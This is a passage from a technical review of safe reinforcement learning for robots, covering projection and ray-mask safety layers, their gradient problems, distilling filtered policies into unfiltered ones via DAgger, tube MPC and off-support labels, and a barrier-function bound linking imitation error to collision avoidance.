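Gros and colleagues advise against projection for Q-learning, where the controller picks the action with the best estimated value. The nearest safe action to the best action is not always the best safe action. Let v₁ be the speed towards the wall and v₂ the speed along it, and suppose the value is

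−(v₁ + v₂ − 2)² − ¼(v₁ − v₂)²

The best unrestricted action is to move at 1 m/s both toward the wall and along it. The filter reduces the speed toward the wall to 0.6 m/s and leaves the speed along it at 1 m/s, which gives a value of −0.20. Increasing the speed along the wall to 1.24 m/s would raise the value to −0.13. They recommend searching for the best action within the safe set. Training the actor through a projection layer can also find this improvement, because the layer passes back the gradient along the wall.

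### A layer compared with a filter in the environment

Markgraf and colleagues prove that a layer and a filter in the environment have the same optimal value function, and therefore the same best achievable return, because the same sequence of proposal, correction and outcome occurs in both. A2C's updates are also identical in both arrangements, so its measured returns and intervention counts match exactly.

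The updates differ for TD3. The table gives mean results without any penalty or added loss. It lists the computing time for training through the layer relative to training with the filter in the environment.

| Task | Return, environment | Return, layer | Interventions, environment | Interventions, layer | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | 194.2 | 199.7 | 12.0 |
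| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | 83.9 | 81.7 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | 17.2 | 23.0 | 12.3 |

Markgraf and colleagues attribute the layer's lower returns on the three harder tasks to its exact Jacobian, which removes the gradient regardless of how accurate the critic is. When the filter is in the environment instead, critic errors can leave some gradient.

Neither arrangement made the raw proposals safe on the harder tasks. An unmodified layer therefore has no benefit here for an engineer who wants a distilled policy, and it takes several times as much computing time.

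### Frank–Wolfe updates

Lin and colleagues avoid the layer's gradient by turning the critic's advice into a target action. Their method, NFWPO, builds on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which optimises within a constraint set by moving a little towards the point that looks best according to the current gradient. Each update has four steps:

- Project the network's proposal onto the safe action set.
- Compute the critic's gradient at the projected action.
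- Find the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of that gradient, and move a small fraction of the way towards it. The result is the reference action.
- Train the network to output the reference action, using squared error.

In the earlier example, the network proposes speeds of 2 and 1 m/s, and the projected action is (0.6, 1). If each speed can range from −2 to 2 m/s, the safe action furthest along the critic's gradient of (−0.6, −1) is (−2, −2). Moving 5% of the way there from the projected action gives a reference action of (0.47, 0.85). Training then moves the network's proposed speed towards the wall from 2 m/s towards 0.47 m/s, whereas training through the projection layer would have left it at 2 m/s. If the target were beyond the margin, the reference speed towards the wall would stay at 0.6 m/s.

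This is imitation learning with labels that a critic has improved. The reference action is always safe because the safe action set is convex. Unlike the plain corrected action, it can also lie inside the boundary when that is better for the task. Each update still requires a projection for every sampled state, but not the projection's derivative.

The experiments used DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, with five random seeds. The tasks were distributing 150 bikes among five stations, setting packet rates in a communications network, moving a two-joint arm under a torque limit and running with a simulated cheetah under a power limit. These are average returns at the end of training:

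| Task | NFWPO | OptLayer | Projection only | Projection and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | −15,132 | −16,686 | −16,123 | −16,123 |
| Network | 13,771 | 1,668 | 1,514 | 9,010 |
| Arm | −4.8 | −7.3 | −11.2 | −8.7 |
| Cheetah | 6,513 | 1,399 | 2,747 | 3,065 |

On the bike task, Lin and colleagues also measured the gradient on both sides of OptLayer. It was never zero at the executed action but was mostly close to zero at the proposed action, which shows that the problem arises in the layer.

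The two right-hand columns are weaker comparisons because their baselines stored corrected actions but mostly used the critic's gradient at unsafe proposals, the mistake described earlier. An environment baseline without this mistake might have done better.

The violation rate of the raw proposals is more informative for distillation. On the cheetah task, NFWPO's proposals broke the limit in 3% of steps, while those of PPO, TRPO and SAC with projection did so in more than 75%. This is good evidence that training toward safe reference actions changes what the network itself proposes. However, the constraints only limited single actions, and a 3% violation rate may be tolerable for a power limit but not for avoiding a wall.

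### Layers that keep the gradient

In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) study safety layers in a setting where losing gradients is especially harmful. Their simulator is differentiable, so they train the policy by passing the reward's gradient back through the physics and then through the layer. With the standard projection, two of ten pendulum runs got stuck. The pendulum's action is one-dimensional, so a single active constraint removes the whole gradient.

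One remedy from Walter and colleagues is to keep the projection and add the per-sample loss described earlier. This brought performance roughly level with training without a safeguard and reduced the stuck pendulum runs from two to one. The stuck runs had more interventions than the others, and the researchers suspect the penalty's weight was too low.

The other remedy is the ray mask, which moves every action towards the centre of the safe set, even those that are already safe. The linear version shrinks the whole action range to fit inside the safe set. Different actions in the same direction from the centre stay distinct, so the Jacobian keeps full rank. A hyperbolic version changes safe actions less and moves most unsafe ones close to the boundary.

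For the robot at h = 0.2 m, with speeds from −2 to 2 m/s, the safe speeds run from −2 to 0.6 m/s and their centre is −0.7 m/s. The three maps then give:

| Proposed speed | Projection | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.30 m/s | −0.22 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.60 m/s | −0.07 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
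| Share of the gradient kept at 2 m/s | 0% | 48% | 6% |

The ray mask solves the optimisation problem but makes direct removal of the layer more dangerous. To drive at the permitted 0.6 m/s, the network has to output 2 m/s. This unsafe raw output is the only optimal choice under the ray mask, whereas a projection layer allows many others. Even to drive at 0.3 m/s, the network has to output about 1.38 m/s under the linear mask.

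The ray mask had mixed results in training. On the quadrotor, average returns were −157 without a safeguard, −251 with the linear mask and −333 with the projection. The hyperbolic mask with a gap penalty did best of all the safeguards on this task. On the building task, the return was −114,164 without a safeguard, −8,793 with the linear mask and −89,167 with the projection. Walter and colleagues think smaller gradients may have stabilised learning in that noisy environment. No run got stuck with the linear mask.

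They also kept the ray mask's forward pass but replaced its Jacobian with the identity. This closed the gap to unsafeguarded training on the quadrotor, but two pendulum runs, one quadrotor run and two building runs got stuck. The substitution gives the correct gradient direction if the action with the highest reward is safe, which a designer usually can't know beforehand. *SAFTER* (2026), which trains a SAC policy through a single-constraint projection, includes the same substitution as an ablation. The substitution doesn't change the executed action, so the comparison isolates the effect of the missing gradient.

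*SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work alongside people, trains through a softened projection. It replaces the hard constraint with a squared penalty of weight κ on the violation. For a single constraint with a of length 1, the share of the normal gradient that survives is 1/(1 + κ). At the wall, a proposal of 2 m/s gives:

| κ | Softened action | Share of the gradient kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 m/s | 50% |
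| 9 | 0.74 m/s | 10% |
| 99 | 0.61 m/s | 1% |

The softened action is unsafe at every finite κ, so it can guide training but can't replace the filter. *SAGE* changes κ on a schedule to reduce the violation as training goes on.

Softening, ray masks and identity Jacobians all restore the critic's gradient towards the wall. But that gradient reflects the task reward, so it pushes the proposal higher when the target lies beyond the wall. A policy that has to work without the layer needs a gradient that points back into the safe set regardless of the task reward.

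### Computing cost and faster layers

Markgraf and colleagues' factors of 3.6 to 12.3 understate how much a layer slows training, because their baseline already solves the filter once per environment step. The extra time goes into solving and differentiating the filter for every batch of training data. The obstacle task slowed down least because its filter only has to check whether a point lies in a set. The other filters check whether a whole set of possible next states lies inside another set, which takes many more variables. On the pendulum, Walter and colleagues measured factors of 4.5 to 5.1 for the projection and 7.5 to 9.9 for the ray mask, relative to training with no safeguard. Both groups used CVXPYlayers, which is convenient but slower than a purpose-built solver.

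Recent work attacks this cost in several ways:

- *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* provides differentiable solvers in C++, and its GPU version handles many problems in one batch.
- *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the solver with about ten fixed iterations, whose parameters reinforcement learning then tunes.
- *FAITH* trains a network to approximate the projection. It adds a learned correction to the proposal, so running the filter takes one forward pass, but safety then holds only up to the network's errors.
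- *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* approximates a learned safety function by a linear one around the proposal, which gives a closed-form correction. One version uses a model of the robot's next state, and errors in that model can turn the correction in the wrong direction. The other predicts the effect of the action directly and avoids the model.

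Chen and colleagues reduce several barriers h₁, …, h_m to one, so that the closed form applies:

h = −(1/β) · log(exp(−βh₁) + … + exp(−βh_m))

The combined value never exceeds the smallest barrier, so keeping it non-negative keeps all of them non-negative. It can be lower than the smallest barrier by up to log(m)/β, which makes the filter more cautious. In a corner with both barriers at 0.2 m and their setting of β = 5, the combined value is 0.061 m. With α = 3 per second, the two speeds towards the walls can total at most 0.37 m/s, compared with 1.2 m/s under separate constraints. In return, the layer removes one direction of the gradient instead of two.

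A separate problem is that the derivative doesn't exist at the boundary itself, a proposal of 0.6 m/s, because it is 1 from below and 0 from above. Gros and colleagues ignore such points because they have zero probability. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) gives a rule for choosing a matrix at these points for any set of linear constraints, and proves that training with Adam, a standard optimiser, converges with that rule.

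Faster solvers make layers more practical, but they compute the same Jacobian. An accurate approximation of the projection will also be nearly flat beyond the boundary. Speed does affect the case for distillation, because the engineer may no longer need to remove the layer if it becomes fast enough to run on the robot.

### Adding a loss that moves the raw output

One advantage of a projection layer for distillation is that it removes the task gradient beyond the boundary. If the designer adds the per-sample loss, the task gradient doesn't oppose it at 2 m/s, so even a small weight on the loss will eventually bring the proposal down to 0.6 m/s. With a penalised reward, however, exploration noise can make a proposal well above the limit worthwhile.

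A policy that proposes actions right at the boundary has no margin for error, and even a small error past it is unsafe. One way to gain a margin is to start the penalty at a stricter limit than the layer enforces. Suppose the layer allows speeds up to 0.6 m/s, the penalty is w times the squared excess over 0.5 m/s, and an extra 1 m/s adds 5 units of return. Between the two limits, the task's gradient raises the proposed speed with a slope of 5, and the penalty lowers it with a slope of 2w times the excess. At w = 50, they balance at 0.55 m/s. For any weight below 25, the proposal rises to 0.6 m/s and stops there because the layer then blocks the task's gradient.

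This calculation treats each state separately, and real networks do worse. On Markgraf and colleagues' building task, the per-sample loss reduced interventions from 23.0 per episode to 8.6 at a weight of 2. On the quadrotor, no weight brought interventions below 170. Some of these corrections may have been tiny, so it is useful to log their size as well as their number.

Alternatively, the designer can leave the raw output as it is and use the trained network and its layer together as a teacher for a new network. The new network learns to imitate the executed actions, such as 0.6 m/s at h = 0.2 m, regardless of what the old network proposed. This works for ray masks as well as projections and needs no gradient through the layer. The teacher is fixed, so its labels don't go out of date, and because it learned from the reward, it can be a better controller to copy than a hand-written one behind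 a filter.

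## Teaching the policy at states the filtered runs never reached

Imitation, gap penalties and projection layers normally take their training states from filtered runs, in which the robot never enters the safety margin at the wall. If the unfiltered policy drives slightly too fast and ends up at h = −0.02 m, the barrier condition requires it to back away at 0.06 m/s or more. The robot never had to back away in a filtered run, so the network has to extrapolate from examples just outside the margin, where the robot mostly drives forwards.

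Filtered runs of a robot that commands its acceleration also lack fast approaches. With Gadipudi and colleagues' settings for such robots, these runs rarely exceed 0.4 m/s at h = 0.2 m, but an unfiltered policy that brakes slightly too late can arrive there at 1 m/s.

Every 10,000 training steps, Gadipudi and colleagues switched the filter off and tested policies that observe the whole scene, with three robots and four obstacles. The filtered training runs had no collisions, but early in training the same policies collided in almost every unfiltered episode. The unfiltered collision rate fell as the policies learned from labels at dangerous states. It dropped below 20% within 50,000 steps for velocity-controlled robots and within 80,000 for acceleration-controlled ones, then stayed near 5%.

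### How small errors grow

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a learner that scores well on the teacher's states can still behave poorly. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε at states the teacher visits, its first mistake may take it to a state the teacher never reached, and it may then be wrong at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can therefore reach T²ε, and in some problems it does grow that fast. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, this bound is 100 mistakes. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be 0.1.

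Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), trains the learner on the states it reaches itself:

- The teacher acts first, and the learner imitates those runs.
- The learner then acts, and the teacher labels every state it visits with the action the teacher would have taken.
- The new labels join the old ones, and the learner trains on the whole collection.
- The last two steps repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

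The extra cost is then at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best available policy on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If it can't, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. A robot that sets its velocity directly can back away from the wall at once, so u is small until it touches the wall. A robot that needs time to brake may crash whatever the teacher does next if it is moving at 2 m/s and is 10 cm from the margin.

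Counting mistakes makes sense when the policy chooses between a few buttons, but not when it outputs a speed. A network that outputs 0.599 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s would be counted as wrong at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measure the size of the errors instead in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, and their main result is more pessimistic. They construct tasks in which the learner's error in its own runs exceeds its error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows like 1.05 to the power T, up to a cap, and is about 130 after 100 steps. The systems in these tasks are stable, meaning that disturbances die out both without control and under the teacher's control.

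As a one-dimensional simplification, suppose each step multiplies a small deviation x by either 1.05 or −1.05 and then adds the learner's correction. The teacher never deviates, so the learner can't tell from its runs which sign is right. A correction of −1.05x cancels the deviation if the sign is positive but more than doubles its size if the sign is negative. In the worst case, no correction proportional to x does better than making no correction, which lets a 1 mm deviation grow to 13 cm in 100 steps.

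The result covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same noise at every state. It applies however the learner uses the teacher's data, including offline reinforcement learning on a fixed log. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error grows exponentially for every type of policy. In one training run on their stable example, the policy's behaviour got worse while its error on held-out teacher data fell. So a falling imitation loss isn't enough to show that a distilled policy is improving.

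Both proofs assume the learner doesn't know how the system moves. An engineer who has written a safety filter usually has a model of at least the relevant part of the motion, so the worst case may not apply. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works, with error growing only in proportion to the horizon, if the teacher stabilises the system and its states are spread out smoothly enough. Filtered runs lack this spread at the edge of the safe set, where it matters most, because the filter keeps them from crossing it.

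The policy can also avoid the problem by committing to several actions at a time. This stopped the exponential growth in Simchowitz and colleagues' experiments, but it seems poorly suited to collision avoidance, because a robot that has committed to its next eight actions can't react if a neighbour turns towards it.

### Where to get the missing states

Because a filter is a function, a program can evaluate it at any state the program can specify, including states just before a crash. This is a large advantage over a human teacher, who can usually demonstrate only in situations that actually arise. Each label takes one filter call, and no robot has to move. The program also needs the observation that the policy would receive at that state, which is easy to compute from positions and velocities but harder if the policy uses camera images.

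The most direct way to collect these states is to follow DAgger, running the learner in simulation without the filter and labeling the states it visits. This finds the learner's actual mistakes, including ones the designer didn't foresee. However, the runs go out of date as the policy changes, and early policies waste time in states a better policy would never visit. Ross and colleagues therefore let the teacher choose some of the actions in early rounds. On hardware, the method causes real collisions. Leaving the filter on would prevent them, but it would also keep the robot from reaching the states the runs are meant to find.

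Adding noise to the teacher's actions broadens the range of states in the data without running the learner. With a safety filter, the noise has to come after the correction, since the filter would remove the dangerous part of any noise in the proposed action. At h = 0.02 m, the filter allows 0.06 m/s. An extra 0.5 m/s of noise takes the robot to h = −0.008 m, just inside the margin and still almost 7 cm from the wall, so a small amount of noise may be acceptable even on hardware. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends keeping some clean runs too, having found a mixture of noisy and clean teacher runs beneficial in imitation experiments on simulated control tasks. However, noise is an inefficient way to produce rare situations, such as three robots meeting in a narrow gap.

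Shifting stored states takes even less compute, because it needs no new rollouts. The program takes a state from the replay buffer, moves the robots by a random amount and calls the filter. The size of the shift is a compromise. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, a robot stored at h = 0.2 m usefully lands past the edge of the margin 25% of the time, but 18% of the time it moves far enough to land inside the wall, where a label has little value.

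The designer can also construct dangerous states directly, for example by placing a robot close to an obstacle and facing it. This gives the most examples of danger per filter call, but only of the kinds of danger the designer thought of. It can also produce states that no policy would reach, and a network with limited capacity may fit those at the expense of states that matter.

These sources work well together. A designer can train on shifted and constructed states first, then run the learner unfiltered in simulation and add the states where it still fails.

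### Using a robust controller to choose the states

Robust control offers a more principled way to decide how far from the stored states to sample. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC using Imitation* (Tagliabue and How, 2023) trains a network to copy a model predictive controller, which plans a short trajectory at every step by solving an optimisation problem. This controller is a robust version that assumes a limit on disturbances such as wind. It plans a path that leaves a safety margin, and a second, simpler controller keeps the vehicle within a fixed distance of that path, in a region called a tube.

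Suppose the plan has the robot at h = 0.20 m, driving towards the wall at 0.3 m/s. The second controller changes the speed by 2 m/s for every metre of deviation. A robot 5 cm too close drives at 0.2 m/s, and one 5 cm too far away drives at 0.4 m/s. With a time step of 0.05 s, the controller removes 10% of any deviation per step. If disturbances move the robot by at most 5 mm per step, a deviation that starts within 5 cm stays within 5 cm, so the tube extends 5 cm to each side of the plan.

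The tube contains every state the robot can reach under the assumed disturbances, so it sets the range for sampling. The second controller's formula supplies the labels, so the optimisation problem does not have to be solved again. Tagliabue and How compare two ways of sampling from a box around the tube. With n state variables, dense sampling takes the box's 2ⁿ corners, and sparse sampling takes the centres of its 2n faces. Their drone has eight state variables, so dense sampling adds 256 examples per time step and sparse sampling adds 16.

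The method was tested on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight in seven seconds. The training runs had no wind, except in the versions with random disturbances, but the test had wind forces of 25–30% of the drone's weight. A run succeeded if it never violated a constraint. Behaviour cloning is plain imitation of the teacher's own runs.

| Training method | Success in wind | Demonstrations until first 100% success |
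|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.0% | not reached |
| DAgger | 97.6% | not reached |
| Behaviour cloning, samples from 5% of the tube | 53.5% | not reached |
| Behaviour cloning, random disturbances | 98.7% | 15 |
| DAgger, random disturbances | 99.1% | 20 |
| Behaviour cloning, sparse tube samples | 99.9% | 1 |
| Behaviour cloning, dense tube samples | 100.0% | 1 |

The narrow and sparse samples both used 16 extra states per step and the same label formula, but the sparse samples covered the whole tube, which raised success from 53.5% to 99.9%. So the added labels have to extend as far from the stored path as the vehicle may drift.

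Dense sampling barely helped here and was much slower. When DAgger collected the data, training took 114 seconds with dense samples and 3.8 seconds with sparse ones. DAgger without the tube also violated constraints while collecting data, which would rule it out on many real machines.

The method requires a limit on disturbances, and errors in the learned policy count towards that limit. The tube in this test allowed for forces of up to 35% of the drone's weight, more than the drone experienced. An earlier version, *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (2021), introduced the sparse sampling for controllers with linear models. For nonlinear models, the second controller must solve its own optimisation problem, so Tagliabue and How approximate its solutions near the recorded path. They can then reduce the approximation error by training further on exact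 demonstrations.

### Off-support distillation, step by step

Gadipudi and colleagues don't have a tube, so they choose the sampling distribution by hand. They call their method off-support safety-filter distillation, where "support" means the states that the replay buffer covers. Every update of the policy repeats these steps:

1. Draw 256 joint states, each with the positions (and velocities, if relevant) of all the robots. About 30% are stored states and another 30% are stored states with random shifts. The shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 m in position and, for robots that command acceleration, 0.5 m/s in velocity.
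2. Construct the remaining 40%. Each keeps the obstacles and goals of a stored state but places robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or one another, heading towards it. Robots that command acceleration get a random speed of up to 2 m/s.
3. Compute the action of a reference controller that drives towards the goal and sideways around anything in the way.
4. Pass the joint action through the training filter. The result is the label y.
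5. Move the policy's actions towards the labels and penalise any violation of the constraints.

The reference controller starts with a vector of length 1 towards the goal. For each object less than 1 m away, it adds a sideways vector of length (1 − clearance) × (how directly the object blocks the way, from 0 to 1). For an obstacle straight ahead with a clearance of 0.2 m, the sideways vector has length 0.8. Scaling the sum to 2 m/s gives an action of 1.56 m/s forwards and 1.25 m/s sideways. If h is also 0.2 m, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The label therefore takes the robot round the obstacle instead of just stopping it.

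The two losses on these states are

L_label = average of ‖π(o_i) − y_i‖² / u_max²

L_violation = average of Σ (violation / u_max)²

where o_i is the observation of robot i and the sum covers every constraint that involves it. The first average leaves out robots that have already reached their goals. For two robots, each is responsible for its own share of the constraint. With the advantage-weighted imitation loss on stored actions, L_AWR, the policy minimises

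10 · L_AWR + 50 · (L_label + 10 · L_violation)

plus a small term that keeps its actions random enough to explore. No gradient passes through the filter.

No robot executes an action in the constructed states, so this part of training can't cause a collision. It requires 512 filter calls per environment step, 256 for each of two updates. At 0.4 ms per call, the figure in Gadipudi and colleagues' own compute estimate, these calls take about 0.2 seconds. A critic that filters every next action would need 16 times as long.

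Unlike DAgger, the method never checks which states the unfiltered policy reaches. If the hand-written distribution omits a kind of state that the deployed policy often visits, a low training loss is little evidence of safety there. The coverage constant in the collision bound measures this mismatch. Gadipudi and colleagues suggest that robots could monitor their own constraint violations after deployment to decide where to add labels next.

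### Labels where no safe action exists

Some constructed states are beyond rescue. For a robot that commands acceleration, Gadipudi and colleagues apply the barrier idea twice. Let v be the speed towards the wall and u the acceleration towards it. The first condition is v ≤ 2h. The second limits how fast the difference 2h − v may shrink, which gives

u ≤ 8h − 6v

The strongest possible braking is −6 m/s², and the margin for these robots is 0.1 m.

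| h | Speed v | Limit on u | Label | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.3 m/s | −0.2 m/s² | −0.2 m/s² | stops before the margin |
| 0.25 m | 1.5 m/s | −7.0 m/s² | −6 m/s² | stops before the margin |
| 0.10 m | 2.0 m/s | −11.2 m/s² | −6 m/s² | hits the wall |

In the last two rows, no available action satisfies the constraint, so the filter returns the one that violates it least, which here is full braking. The label therefore no longer means that the action is safe. In the second row, the robot still stops in time because the barrier condition is stricter than physically necessary. In the third, it crashes, but at a lower speed than it would have without braking.

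These labels are probably still worth learning, since a policy that has never seen such a state might accelerate. But the violation penalty needs adjusting, because if it required −11.2 m/s², it would keep penalising a policy that already brakes as hard as it can. Gadipudi and colleagues cap the requirement at what the robot can achieve.

Doomed states also complicate evaluation. The residual is the amount by which the policy's action violates the filter's constraint. For robots that command acceleration, every policy trained with these labels had a root mean square residual of 1.15 to 1.25 m/s² on the sampled states, whatever its imitation loss, because the labels' own violations dominated it. On the states that the unfiltered policy visited with three robots and four obstacles, the residual was 0.06 m/s². An engineer who looked only at the sampled states might reject a good policy, so it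 helps to log the label's violation alongside the policy's.

### What the extra labels achieved

Gadipudi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. They trained three robots with four obstacles, acceleration control and a sensing range of 3 m, then tested the policies without the filter. They also tested the policies, without retraining, on 16 robots and two obstacles. Each cell shows the share of episodes with a collision, followed by the share of robots that reached their goals, over three training runs with 100 episodes each.

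| Training | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% / 99.9% | 100.0% / 99.9% |
| SAC and labels | 0.0% / 95.4% | 13.0% / 99.6% |
| IQL and labels (full method) | 0.0% / 93.4% | 7.0% / 99.6% |
| Labels only | 0.0% / 93.2% | 2.0% / 92.6% |

The labels made by far the largest difference. Every variant with them avoided collisions in the training scenes, even the one using SAC, whose critic suffers from action aliasing. With the labels, it mattered much less that IQL learns only from executed actions. IQL outperformed SAC only with 16 robots, at 7.0% against 13.0%, and three training runs are a small sample for judging a difference of that size.

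The coverage problem is clearest when IQL is used alone. With 16 robots, the policy collided in every episode because the buffer contained no crowded near-collisions for it to learn from.

The policies with labels were safer, but about 5–7% of their robots didn't reach their goals in the training scenes. Even with the filter switched on, only 95% of robots did. The policies without labels got more robots to their goals, partly because they didn't avoid collisions.

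With 16 robots, training on labels alone was safer than the full method, since nothing pulled the policy away from the labels towards a higher reward. But keeping the reward-driven loss at a lower weight was just as safe as labels alone and left far fewer robots stranded. When Gadipudi and colleagues cut the weight from 10 to 3, collisions fell to 1.7% and 99.5% of robots reached their goals. Raising it to 30 increased collisions to 36.0%.

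The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the constructed states. Removing their labels also removes the violation penalty and the labels on ordinary stored states, and no run labels only the stored states. Tagliabue and How's comparison of narrow and wide sampling is better evidence on that point, though it concerns a different kind of teacher.

The labels also didn't prevent collisions for every network. Policies that observed the whole scene through a standard network collided in 7.3% of episodes with velocity control and 8.3% with acceleration control, always with an obstacle. These policies cut inside the margin at narrow gaps, where the locally sensing policies waited. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the network design seems a likelier explanation than the sensing range. The locally sensing policies used a different network, which applies attention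 to a list of nearby objects, and that network had no collisions in the training scenes even with unlimited range.

### Comparison with CBF-RL

Gadipudi and colleagues also compared their full method with CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues designed for a single robot. Both methods trained behind the same filter and ran without it. These are the results with local sensing, again as collisions followed by goals reached:

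| Robots and obstacles | Control | Full method | CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | velocity | 0.0% / 100% | 0.0% / 99.3% |
| 3 and 2 | velocity | 0.0% / 100% | 5.7% / 37.7% |
| 3 and 4 | velocity | 0.0% / 95.4% | 4.7% / 0.0% |
| 1 and 4 | acceleration | 0.0% / 100% | 2.7% / 99.0% |
| 3 and 2 | acceleration | 0.0% / 100% | 22.7% / 99.3% |
| 3 and 4 | acceleration | 0.0% / 93.4% | 44.0% / 11.4% |

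The full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. CBF-RL was about as good with one robot and much worse with three. However, this wasn't the original CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues trained with PPO. Gadipudi and colleagues re-implemented the penalty on a multi-robot version of SAC. They tried penalty weights of 0.3, 1 and 3, with one training run each, and chose 3, which gave the fewest collisions. Since 3 was also the highest weight they tried, a higher one might have been safer.

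The baseline also failed to learn the task. With three robots and four obstacles, it reached at most 13% of goals even with the filter on. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to its reward, which penalises approaching any constraint, because every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. But the penalty is zero if the approach is slow enough to satisfy the barrier condition. Random exploration often breaks that condition in tight spaces, which may explain much of the failure.

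Gadipudi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the algorithm fixed. They ran three versions of SAC behind the same filter on the scenes with three robots, four obstacles and acceleration control. Plain SAC collided in 98.3% of episodes. With CBF-RL's penalty it collided in 44.0% and reached 11.4% of goals, and with the labels it had no collisions and reached 95.4%. For robot teams trained with SAC, this is good evidence that labels work better than a penalised reward. The evidence is much weaker for a single robot trained with PPO, where Yang and colleagues' penalty worked well.

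## From imitation error to a bound on collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues use a chain of inequalities to connect distillation loss to safety, since a low loss alone isn't evidence of safety. The loss limits how far the policy's actions are from the labels, this distance limits how badly the actions break the filter's constraint, and the size of the violation limits how far the robot can cross into the safety margin. For robots that set their own velocity, the chain is short and easy to prove. Turning it into a collision probability requires an assumption about which states the deployed robot visits, and the resulting numerical bounds are much weaker.

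### From the loss to the residual

The filter accepts an action u if a·u ≥ b. The residual of a policy π at state x is the amount by which its own action misses this condition:

ν(x) = max(b − a·π(x), 0)

In the wall example, the residual is the amount by which the policy's speed exceeds 3h. At h = 0.2 m, a policy that drives at 0.75 m/s has a residual of 0.15 m/s, and one that drives at 0.5 m/s has a residual of zero. Computing the residual takes one dot product and no solver.

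Let y be the label and e = ‖π(x) − y‖ the label error. Adding and subtracting a·y gives

b − a·π(x) = (b − a·y) + a·(y − π(x))

The first bracket is at most ε, the label's own violation, which is zero wherever the filter can satisfy its constraints. The last term is at most ‖a‖e, because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. Therefore

ν ≤ ‖a‖e + ε

The length ‖a‖ is 1 for an obstacle or a wall and √2 for a pair of robots, whose constraint involves both of their actions.

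The loss L_label is the average squared error per robot, divided by u_max². While all n robots are still on their way to their goals, the team's root-mean-square (RMS) label error is therefore u_max√(nL_label). With five robots, a top speed of 2 m/s and a loss of 0.012, this gives the 0.49 m/s mentioned earlier. That is about ten times the measured residual, because the inequality treats every error as if it pointed at the obstacle.

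### From the residual to the barrier

The next step uses the fact that h is a convex function of position, which means that it never lies below its tangent. For a flat wall h is linear. For a round obstacle it is the distance to the centre minus a constant, which is also convex. If the robot moves by w from position p, then

h(p + w) ≥ h(p) + ∇h·w

In one time step, the unfiltered robot moves by w = Δt·π(x). Since a = ∇h and b = −αh, the definition of the residual gives ∇h·π(x) ≥ −αh − ν. Substituting this, and writing h′ for the barrier value at the next step,

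h′ ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − Δt·ν

With ν = 0, this is the bound for filtered runs. To follow a longer run, let c = 1 − αΔt, which is 0.85 at the wall, and apply the inequality repeatedly:

h_t ≥ cᵗh₀ − Δt(ν_(t−1) + cν_(t−2) + c²ν_(t−3) + …)

If no residual exceeds some value ν̄, the bracket is at most ν̄(1 + c + c² + …) = ν̄/(1 − c) = ν̄/(αΔt). For a robot that starts in the safe set, it follows that

h_t ≥ −ν̄/α

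at every step, however long the run. A collision requires h < −ρ, where ρ is the width of the safety margin. So there is no collision as long as every residual stays below αρ, the residual budget.

The result has a continuous-time precursor in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018), which showed that under a bounded disturbance, a suitable controller keeps the system in a set slightly larger than the safe set. The set widens by a quantity that grows with the disturbance, divided by the barrier's gain. Here the disturbance is the network's error. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) applies the same idea to networks that approximate a control formula, and concludes that these networks keep the system close to safe.

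Convexity also removes the need for the extra safety margin usually added in discrete time. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that satisfying the barrier condition only at sample times does not guarantee safety in general. One of their general corrections would lower the wall filter's limit from 3h to 3h − 0.3 m/s, so the robot would have to stop 0.1 m before the margin. A sharper correction depends on how h curves during a step, and it adds no margin for a velocity-controlled robot with a convex barrier.

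### The residual budget at the wall

At the wall the budget is 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 m/s. Suppose the policy always drives 0.2 m/s too fast. At the edge of the margin, where it should stop, it continues at 0.2 m/s. Past the edge, the filter would make the robot back away, at a speed that increases with its distance past the edge. At h = −0.067 m, the required retreat is 0.2 m/s, which cancels the policy's excess speed, so the robot comes to rest about 8 mm from the wall. A policy whose excess speed never exceeds 0.2 m/s stays at least as far away.

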